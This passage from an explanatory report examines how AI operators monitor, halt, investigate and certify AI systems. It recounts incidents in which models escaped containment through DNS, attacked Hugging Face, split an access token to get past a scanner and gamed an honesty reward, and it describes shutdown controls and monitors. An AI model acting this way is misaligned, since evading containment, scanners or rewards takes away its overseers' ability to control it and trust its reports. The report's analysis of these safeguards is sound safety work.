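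Suppose the new scores move 60 elderly patients from high risk to low, and ten of them later deteriorate. If the ward system misses 2% of deteriorating patients on its early setting and 10% on its late one, the expected number of misses among those ten rises from 0.2 to 1. Each vendor can show that its own product complies, but only the hospital can see both. The hospital therefore needs a list of which systems use each other's outputs, and it should test those systems together whenever one of them changes.

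### Update opacity

An update can cause mistakes by people as well as by other software, because people's habits may still fit the old version. Suppose the drug-dose assistant has always proposed doses 25% too high for patients with weak kidneys. Doctors have noticed, so they cut these doses by a fifth, which gives the right amount. The vendor then corrects the error, but doctors who haven't heard about the correction still cut the doses by a fifth, and their patients get only 80% of what they need.

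Ferrario and Hatherley use the term "update opacity" for cases where even expert users can't tell why an updated system answers the same input differently from the old version. The reason may be that nobody recorded what changed, that the record is in a document users never see, or that it is too technical or too long to be useful to them. Neither the AI Act nor ordinary engineering practice solves this, because the Act mainly addresses whether a change requires a new assessment, and engineers write their records mostly for other engineers.

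The main example in their paper is an imaginary system that advises doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer them or wait. After eight months of use, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the vendor retrains the system on recent cases. Its overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients and changes its advice in many borderline cases. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the changes keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The vendor can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

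Telling users about every update would not help, because they would stop reading the notices. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold instead. The vendor chooses a set of measurements and records their values at release. After each update it measures them again and calculates the total difference. If the system has dropped to a lower level of performance, the vendor has to escalate, for example by rolling back or reassessing it. If it is still at the same level but the total difference exceeds a limit, ε, the vendor tells users:

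|change in measurement 1| + |change in measurement 2| + … > ε

Suppose the limit for the stroke system is ten percentage points:

| Measurement | At release | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 94% | 95% | 1 point |
| Patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Night-time patients who trigger an alert | 12% | 15% | 3 points |
| Total | | | 12 points |

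The total is above ten, so the vendor has to tell users. The doctors get a short notice, on the screen where they make the decision, that advice on transferring patients over 75 may have changed. Managers get a summary, and auditors get the full record. The hospital confirms that it has received the notice, so an investigator can later establish who knew what.

The rule works only if someone has chosen the right measurements. A vendor who recorded only the share of correct recommendations would find a difference of one percentage point and tell nobody. It is therefore important to ask experienced users, before release, which of the system's behaviors they rely on.

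Comparing every version to the original release also fails when the vendor announces an update and then rolls it back. The difference is then zero, so the rule requires no notice, but the doctors have by then adjusted to the update and the old behaviour will surprise them. Comparing each version with the last one that users heard about would be better. Ferrario and Hatherley have not yet tested how notices affect the way people rely on a system, so the proposal rests on the argument and the imagined case.

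### What monitoring costs

At one minute per conversation, reviewing 5,000 conversations a day takes 83 hours, or about twelve people reading for seven hours each. An operator with a thousand users can't afford this, and would have too few conversations for the statistics to work anyway. It will have to rely more on safeguards that don't need this kind of monitoring, or pool its records with other operators that use the same system in similar ways.

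Reviewers at the retailer also read about 1.8 million conversations a year, in which customers mention their addresses, illnesses and children, and most of those customers will never know. Software can remove names and addresses first, but it may also remove what a reviewer needs, such as the age of the child who swallowed a battery. If a classifier screens the conversations first, people read fewer of them, although a program still processes every one. Anthropic's experience shows that privacy rules slow the detection of faults, but this isn't a good reason to abandon them. The retailer could decide in advance who may open unreported conversations during an investigation, how many, and for how long, so that engineers don't have to argue about it while a fault continues.

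False alarms also take up staff time and lead people to ignore real alarms. Suppose the retailer has 40 indicators, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm every 30 days. It will get about 15 false alarms a year. If two real faults occur that year and the indicators catch 92% of them, only about one alarm in nine is real.

Raising each alarm's threshold from 23 harmful replies to 26 reduces false alarms to about three a year, so that about one alarm in three is real. It also lowers the chance of catching a doubling within 30 days from 92% to 79%. This may be a good trade-off for minor harm, such as rude replies, but it would be a poor one for unsafe repair advice. There, the retailer might keep the threshold at 23 and respond to each alarm first with a limited check, such as reading another 5,000 conversations the same day.

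## Stopping, investigating and checking that a repair worked

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI needed a dependable way to stop the run after an alert, since a more sensitive alarm would have saved a few minutes at most.

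### Who may stop a system

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders make the decision and can reject a recommendation even when it is right. A committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, proposes that four groups should each have to agree before a risky release, and that each should also have a "big red button" for emergencies. It argues that such a veto would have prevented the Challenger launch, which engineers could only advise against. A veto could plausibly have stopped the launch the night before. But the engineers had accepted damage to the kind of seal that failed for years, and a veto doesn't help when the people who hold it don't yet see the danger.

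It helps to treat stopping and restarting as separate powers. A mistaken halt usually wastes some hours of work, so an operator can let many people order one. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, who studied American aircraft carriers in the 1980s, found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flight operations without asking a superior. The navy didn't punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. Restarting is a slower decision, and a mistaken restart can bring the hazard back, so it makes sense to require more people to agree to it.

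OpenAI moved in this direction after the September incident. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review these documents, and that each could veto the run.

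Suppose three reviewers can each veto a run, and each wrongly approves 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly blocks 5% of safe ones. If they judge independently, all three will approve only 2.7% of dangerous runs, and at least one will block about 14% of safe ones. If they all rely on the same misleading test report, the share of dangerous runs that get through could be close to 30%, about the same as with one reviewer, and the company would still have the delays of three vetoes.

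### Fixed triggers, judgement and speed

A fixed trigger stops the system whenever a measurement crosses a set threshold. It works at any hour and regardless of pressure to launch, but it also stops the system for false alarms. People can tell a false alarm from a real problem if they have time and nobody is pressing them to continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what happens when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. They use their judgement, but if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

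OpenAI's later guidelines add that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped on 20 September, when somebody acknowledged the alert after three minutes. Acknowledging an alert shows only that a person has seen it. A safer rule would pause the run automatically unless a named person has recorded a reason to let it continue.

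OpenAI has since built a central system for halting research work. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output can continue for up to 35 seconds after a decision to stop a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) attributes the delay to stored permissions. A job must request permission each time it needs more output from the model, and the system refuses once somebody has marked the job for termination. However, the software that grants permission stores recent answers, so an earlier approval can remain valid for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay.

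The 35 seconds cover only the last stage of the response:

| Stage | 20 September | With a 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|
| Until the alert | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| Until a person acknowledges it | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Until the model stops | About 150 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Total | About 168 minutes | Under 19 minutes |

This assumes that the person orders the halt immediately. If the teams use their full 30 minutes, the halt takes effect about 46 minutes after the model's first unauthorised action. Even an instant halt doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and a program it started on someone else's computer may keep running.

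Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's classifier for detecting attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks any such action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits testing, where a false alarm ends only one test run.

Control Room also stops all output if it breaks down or somebody tampers with it. This behavior, which engineers call failing closed, prevents a model from escaping control by disabling Control Room. Control Room covers OpenAI's advanced research, and the company has separate procedures for withdrawing its public products.

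A shutdown mechanism needs its own tests, because a fault in it may show only in an emergency. If the operator triggers 29 real halts at random times and all of them work, it can be 95% confident that the mechanism fails less than one time in ten. A month of daily drills would therefore give only modest assurance, but OpenAI would probably have benefited from it in September.

### Full withdrawal or restriction

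Stopping a product can hurt people who depend on it, whereas stopping a research model delays research. Suppose a hospital switches off its drug-dose assistant, which proposes 2,000 doses a day, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to work out each dose by hand. That is 100 hours of extra work a day, or about 14 pharmacists working seven hours each. If the hospital doesn't have them, patients will wait for their drugs, and tired staff will make mistakes of their own.

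If the known fault affects only children, who receive 200 of the doses, the hospital could switch the assistant off for them alone, which would cut the extra work to ten hours a day. But this is safe only if the hospital has good reason to think adults are unaffected. When nobody knows the cause, a full stop is easier to defend, and the operator can narrow it as the investigation rules things out. The hospital should also rehearse working without the assistant, because pharmacists who haven't calculated a dose for two years will take longer than three minutes per dose.

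OpenAI's first pause of the summer followed this pattern. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work job by job. It stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release for two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that didn't yet meet the new security standard. The company moved safety research to the secure environments first, which was sensible because it needed that research to learn what had gone wrong.

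Another reason for the pause, besides the attack, was OpenAI's early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

The September pause was broader in some respects. It covered training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates it from 20 September to 1 October. The second pause therefore lasted eleven days, slightly less than the first, even though the measures introduced as a result of the first had failed. But the length of a pause is poor evidence of how careful it was, because a company can close a small gap properly in a week or spend two months on the wrong repair.

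Anthropic also started by halting all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its staff found records suggesting that Claude had reached real systems. It restarted its internal evaluations after adding the classifier, searching recent records for other escapes and moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation. Outside evaluators had to commit to similar precautions before resuming.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic believed its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks, so the two companies' responses were more alike than the Axios report suggested.

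In October, after discovering that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction lets testing continue without one dangerous capability. It works however the model behaves, provided the isolation is real. But Anthropic learns less about how Claude behaves on the open web, where customers will use it. Anthropic's August advice to outside evaluators contains a reasonable condition for restoring access, which is that the people running a test can reliably detect and halt a model that goes beyond its permitted task.

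### Finding the cause before assigning blame

Blaming the September delay on the person who acknowledged the alert but didn't stop the run, and replacing them, would leave the broken shutdown mechanism in place. It is more useful for investigators to ask what the person saw on the screen, whether they thought the shutdown had worked, and why they had no sign that it hadn't. Investigators can be fair to everyone else without excusing someone who deliberately disabled the alarm.

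Investigators who stop at individual mistakes can miss problems in the wider process, as Anthropic's account of its training environments shows. These environments are collections of tasks with automatic rewards, and some of them reward a model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false positives. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was also producing environments faster than it could check them, which telling reviewers to be more careful would not have fixed. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the checking process, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

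Anthropic then tested whether such flaws could explain the summer's break-ins. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the UK AI Security Institute and Hugging Face incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated container and attacked other simulated systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

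This experiment is better evidence than a plausible story because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. It shows that rewarded cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in the actual incidents, since Anthropic did not train its released models on 80 flawed environments alone. Anthropic claims only that the flaws may have been partly responsible.

Near misses give investigators more evidence than accidents do. If one in 1,000 of the retailer's false reassurances leads to a fire or an injury, there are 999 harmless ones for every accident, and each could reveal the same fault. The best-known scheme for collecting reports of near misses is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes in confidence. The US aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional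 violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Managers can easily misread the number of reports. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams and found that the better-led ones reported more medication errors, most likely because their nurses felt safer admitting to them. A retailer that rewards teams for having few near misses may get fewer reports without becoming any safer. It would do better to compare reports with an independent count, such as the number of faults that reviewers find in a random sample.

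Staff also need protection when the danger comes from their own managers' decisions. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Because the law covers only some employees and some dangers, the retailer's engineers would need the retailer to promise similar protection, preferably with a way to reach somebody outside their line of management.

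OpenAI's guidelines would make senior managers answer for the safety case and the response to incidents in their performance reviews. This gives managers a reason to spend money on safety, but also a reason to play incidents down. The company can reduce that temptation by judging managers on how quickly they disclosed and repaired problems, not on how many incidents occurred.

### What to show before restarting

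OpenAI said it would end the September pause only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done further red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes these conditions from the company's technical report.

Both were necessary. The model had escaped through a DNS resolver, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Blocking that route would prove only that one route was closed. The July repairs had also dealt with known weaknesses, and the agent found another way out a month after OpenAI announced those repairs. The safety case depends on the claim that the model has *no* route to the internet, which is much harder to support.

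OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, describes using the company's strongest models as attackers. The tests revealed ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. It is good that OpenAI found these weaknesses before another incident exposed them, but finding so many suggests that there may be more.

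An operator can estimate how many holes remain undiscovered by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds ten holes, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all holes. Its eight would then be 40% of a total of 20. The teams have found 14 different holes between them, so about six remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the holes that are hardest to find.

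OpenAI has made some of the temporary restrictions permanent. Its advanced training runs without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the containment. Monitoring automatically halts a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also requires a review each time a model moves from research to staff use, and again when it moves from staff use to public release.

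Sometimes developers have to repair the model as well as its surroundings. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped in September, and to start a new run with better alignment training instead. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits, then changed the training environments where it had learned them. Anthropic could have kept the three days of training and trained the habits away, but it would then have had to show that they were gone and not just hidden.

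The most direct way to check a repair is to recreate the situation in which the system failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work unaided for very long periods and got round restrictions during internal use. In one instance, a scanner blocked an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

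A model doesn't misbehave every time, so the operator should also replay the unrepaired version to measure how often it does. If the unrepaired model repeats a bad action in 30% of replays, ten clean replays of the repaired model are fairly strong evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired model would produce the same result only about 3% of the time. If it repeats the action in only 5% of replays, it would produce ten clean ones about 60% of the time.

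OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, it discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face from a test environment. The repair may have worked where OpenAI had applied it. But the company did not yet monitor every training and evaluation run in which models used tools, so the evidence from internal use showed little about the unmonitored runs. After any repair, an operator should list the other places where the same fault could occur.

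A finding should also change the documents and tests that failed to predict it. When the retailer's warehouse changed its product codes, the recall filter let through every message about products with the new codes. A programmer could fix that in an hour by teaching the filter to read them. A fuller response would look like this:

| What to change | Change |
|---|---|
| Filter | Hold back any message about a product whose code it doesn't recognise |
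| Tests | Add old, new and damaged codes to the 900 test messages |
| Safety case | State the assumption that the warehouse and the recall list use the same codes |
| Indicator | Raise an alarm when the share of failed lookups doubles within an hour |
| Procedure | Require the warehouse to warn the filter's engineers before it changes a format |

The retailer should also be less confident in its ability to foresee problems. If three incidents in a year came from assumptions that nobody had written down, the safety case probably leaves out other assumptions too.

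### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, repaired a fault in its cars while they were in service and then found that it recurred. American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove round such a bus while children were getting off.

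Cameras on the school district's buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between the start of the school year in August and late November. At least five of these passes happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while buses were loading and unloading, which would have restricted them for only a few hours a day. Waymo declined, and the district had no power to impose the restriction.

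In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a legal notice that a safety defect exists and that the manufacturer is correcting it, and a software recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo had already installed the corrected software by 17 November, but the Austin district recorded more illegal passes after that date, including some after the recall. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order a recall, began its own inquiry.

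The recurrences show that the update did not remove the hazard, though it may have made it rarer. Nineteen passes in about 14 weeks is an average of 1.4 a week. At that rate, about a quarter of weeks would have no violations by chance, so one such week after an update would be almost no evidence that the repair had worked. To be 95% confident that a repair had cut the rate by nine-tenths, the district would need about 22 school weeks with no violations, which is more than half a school year.

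Children shouldn't have to take part in that test. Waymo could gather evidence much faster by driving past parked buses on a closed track, in different light and from different directions, and replaying recorded encounters in simulation. It would still need to check the result on the road, because the earlier tests had evidently missed something. Counting per encounter with a stopped bus would also be fairer than counting per week, since fleets grow and schools close for holidays. The district's cameras also let an outsider see whether the repair had worked, a check that few operators of AI systems have.

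### Whether these practices reduce harm

Most of the evidence for these practices comes from outside AI, and it is too weak to justify how confidently people recommend them. Research on high-reliability organisations, including the study of aircraft carriers, began with organisations that already had good records and described what they did. It rarely examined similar organisations with bad records. If those organisations also let junior staff stop work, the practice may not explain the difference in records.

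In 2007, Lynda Robson and colleagues published a systematic review of workplace safety management systems, meaning organised programmes of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and audits. They found 23 relevant articles, of which 13 met their quality standard, and they rated only one of those highly. The results were mostly favourable and none showed harm, but they concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend for or against such systems.

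Favourable results call for caution partly because a repair made after an unusually bad period can seem to work even if it has no effect. Suppose a factory averages four injuries a year, has eight in a bad year, and introduces near-miss reporting in response. The next year should bring about four injuries even if the reporting does nothing. A manager who compares the two years will conclude that the reporting halved the injuries.

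Peter Bishop's statistical model, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe, also gives a mathematical argument that repair reduces harm. The model accounts for operators correcting software after it fails. Each fault can then cause only so many failures before somebody removes it, so the total number of failures can have a limit, whereas without repair it keeps growing for as long as the system runs.

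A simplified version shows what matters most. If people notice a share *s* of failures, and a share *r* of repairs succeed, each fault will cause an average of 1/(*s* × *r*) failures before it is gone. Suppose the retailer's agent has ten hidden faults:

| Failures noticed | Repairs that work | Failures before all ten faults are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 80% | 625 |
| 1 in 50 | 95% | 526 |
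| 1 in 5 | 80% | 63 |

Better repairs help a little in this example, but noticing ten times as many failures prevents nine-tenths of them. This is the best quantitative case for near-miss reporting. Speed also matters, because the calculation assumes that the retailer repairs a fault as soon as somebody notices it. If a fault causes 20 failures a day, waiting a week to repair it adds 140 failures.

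The calculation also assumes that repairs don't create new faults. That is often reasonable for a correction to the recall filter, which engineers can read line by line. It is doubtful for an AI model, because retraining to remove one unwanted behaviour can change others.

AI developers have published little direct evidence. OpenAI says that improving its models on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but gives no figures. Anthropic suspects that checking its training environments prevented worse incidents, and its experiment with 80 flawed environments supports this. That experiment is closer to a controlled trial than most research on accidents. Researchers can't observe the same airline both with and without a safety programme, but a developer can restart two copies of a model from the same point, repair one, and count how often each goes wrong.

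## Using certificates and outside assessors as checks on the practice

Most people who rely on an AI system can't run experiments on copies of it or watch the staff who monitor and repair it. They have to depend on someone else's examination, which may come from a body that issues certificates or an assessor who spends months inside the company. Both can provide useful evidence, but they often cover less than the buyer wants to know.

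### What each kind of certificate covers

Suppose the vendor of the drug-dose assistant sends the hospital three certificates. A regulator has authorised the assistant as a medical device. An auditing firm has certified the vendor's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI. The vendor's head of safety has passed an examination in AI governance.

| What the certificate is for | What it is evidence of | How long it lasts | What it leaves open |
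|---|---|---|---|
| A product | A particular version met set requirements for a stated use | Until it expires, or until a change calls for a new assessment | How the product performs with this hospital's records, patients and staff |
| An organisation's procedures | The organisation has policies, risk assessments and reviews, and followed them in the cases the auditors sampled | Usually three years, with a shorter audit each year | Whether any particular product is safe |
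| A person's competence | The person knew the material on the day of the examination | Often two or three years, renewable with further training | Whether the employer lets them act on what they know |

The product certificate is the closest of these to a safety finding, but it is hard to justify for AI. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, explains that an engineer can trace any value in a conventional program back to the requirement behind it, but generally not in a neural network. Some AI systems are exceptions because their requirements can be stated mathematically. One such system deals with ruptured anchor lines on offshore platforms, and engineers proved the range of conditions in which it works safely. Nobody can state the requirements for a conversation that exactly, so a product certificate for the retailer's customer agent would depend mostly on test results, with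 all their limits.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the part of the organisation that the owner put forward, which may be a single department. The standard also lets each organisation set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two certified companies may tolerate very different rates of harm. Auditors see only a sample of the work. If the retailer skipped the review for three of its 20 releases in a year and the auditors examine five releases at random, they have a 40% chance of finding nothing wrong. A certificate is still worth something, because a company with no procedures at all would probably fail the audit. But a buyer can't tell from a certificate how carefully the assessors read the evidence, and the Nimrod's adviser signed off a safety case without reading the reports behind it.

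Certificates of competence matter mostly when the people who hold them also have authority. A well-qualified head of safety who can only advise against a release may be no more effective than the engineers who advised against launching Challenger.

### The argument for certifying outcomes

The hospital could not learn from any of these certificates whether patients do better with the assistant than without it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, distinguish "responsible" AI, which depends on a company's internal process, from "trustworthy" AI, which depends on real-world results that outsiders can verify. They propose that independent bodies certify those results, including benefits as well as the absence of harm.

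The economic argument for certificates comes from George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount all of them equally. Suppose a retailer would pay an extra £500,000 a year for an AI agent it knew was carefully built, and that this care costs the vendor £200,000 a year. If every vendor claims to be careful but buyers think only one in five is telling the truth, they will pay only £100,000 extra. A careful vendor then loses £100,000 a year on the extra work, while a careless one gains £100,000 by making the same claims.

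A certificate can correct this if it separates careful vendors from careless ones well enough. If the certifier passes nine in ten careful vendors and one in ten careless ones, 69% of certified vendors are careful, and the certificate is worth about £346,000. If it still passes nine in ten careful vendors but also passes six in ten careless ones, only 27% of certified vendors are careful. The certificate is then worth £136,000, and being careful is once again a money-losing choice. A lenient certifier is nearly as bad as none, and certifiers have some reason to be lenient if vendors choose and pay them.

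Investors seem to have the same difficulty as buyers. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information doesn't solve the problem, because competitors and lawyers can use the weaknesses a company documents against it, which puts it at a disadvantage to companies that keep quiet.

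This is a good argument, and it fits the distinction that Rae and Provan draw between safety work and the safety of work. But a new system has no outcomes yet, so people would have to use it uncertified while the certifier waits for evidence, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the evidence is in. Rare harms are also hard to detect in outcomes, for the same statistical reasons that they are hard to detect in tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call trustworthiness a continuous property that depends on repeated evidence, so their certificate would need frequent renewal and would suit an assistant that changes twice a year better than an agent that changes 20 times a year.

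### Recalls of authorised medical devices

Some AI-enabled medical devices are recalled soon after they are authorised. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* in *JAMA Health Forum*. They examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

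The study is good evidence that authorisation doesn't guarantee that a device is safe. One device in 16 had at least one recall, and those devices averaged three recalls each. The study is weaker evidence that AI devices fail unusually early, because most of them were new. If a regulator authorises devices at a steady pace for four years, and the chance of a recall is the same at every age, 44% of the recalls in that period will come within a year of a device's authorisation. This is because the newest devices have had time only for early recalls.

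A recall of an AI device also may not involve the AI, since these products contain ordinary software and hardware too. The number of recalls depends on how much people use a device and how hard anyone looks for faults. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may make worse products, but they probably also sell more of them and have more staff checking for faults. The link between recalls and a lack of clinical trials is uncertain too, because the FDA's usual route for these devices seldom requires a trial, so most devices without recalls will also have lacked one.

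### How the law joins approval to later duties

The EU's AI Act combines a one-time check with duties that last as long as the system is in use. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers do this themselves for most systems in listed areas such as employment, but an outside body is often involved for products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices. A certificate from such a body lasts at most four years for systems in the listed areas and five for those products, and the provider can renew it only after a reassessment.

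After the sale, the provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan, collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. The organisation using the system must monitor it too, and must stop using it and tell the provider if it appears to present a risk. The hospital would therefore have legal duties of its own that the vendor's certificate doesn't fulfil.

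Like the rules on updates, these duties don't apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the original date, August 2026, which the EU postponed. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are further along. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand documents from these models' providers, run its own evaluations and request corrections.

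Martino Lena objects that the Commission has to enforce criteria that the companies largely wrote themselves. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the code leaves them a lot of discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. For example, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. That may have been a reasonable decision, but it was a judgement about acceptable risk, and nothing obliged OpenAI to present it as one. Martino Lena wants regulators to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that each company has to explain its decision at every point.

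California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can fine them for breaking these rules, including by not following their own framework, but it doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

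*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that governments don't yet know enough to write good detailed rules, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check it. The report calls the law a critical first step that New York and Illinois have already imitated, but says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will take over AI research.

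The "trust" half of the arrangement is stronger than the "verify" half. The report may also be slightly too favourable to the companies. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer works at Transluce, a research organisation that assesses OpenAI's tests. The report discloses all of this, and experts on the subject without such connections are hard to find.

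### Visiting auditors and embedded assessors

An auditor who comes once a year mostly sees that week's work and the organisation's earlier records. Suppose the retailer's review board works properly for nine months and cuts corners for the other three. If the records look the same throughout, an auditor who visits on a random day has only a one-in-four chance of arriving during the bad period. Somebody who sits near the board all year would probably notice the change within days.

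In AI development, the usual outside check was even briefer, with evaluators testing a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some dangers come from models used only by the company's own staff, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested.

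Assessors can instead examine the whole company at regular intervals. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of model releases. The developers approved which private information METR could publish.

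Embedded assessors work inside the company they assess. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, since some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Outsiders can see that evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

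OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but can't block a report |
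| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six staff, four months) | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would detect it | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a test of its monitors likely to follow | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
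| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

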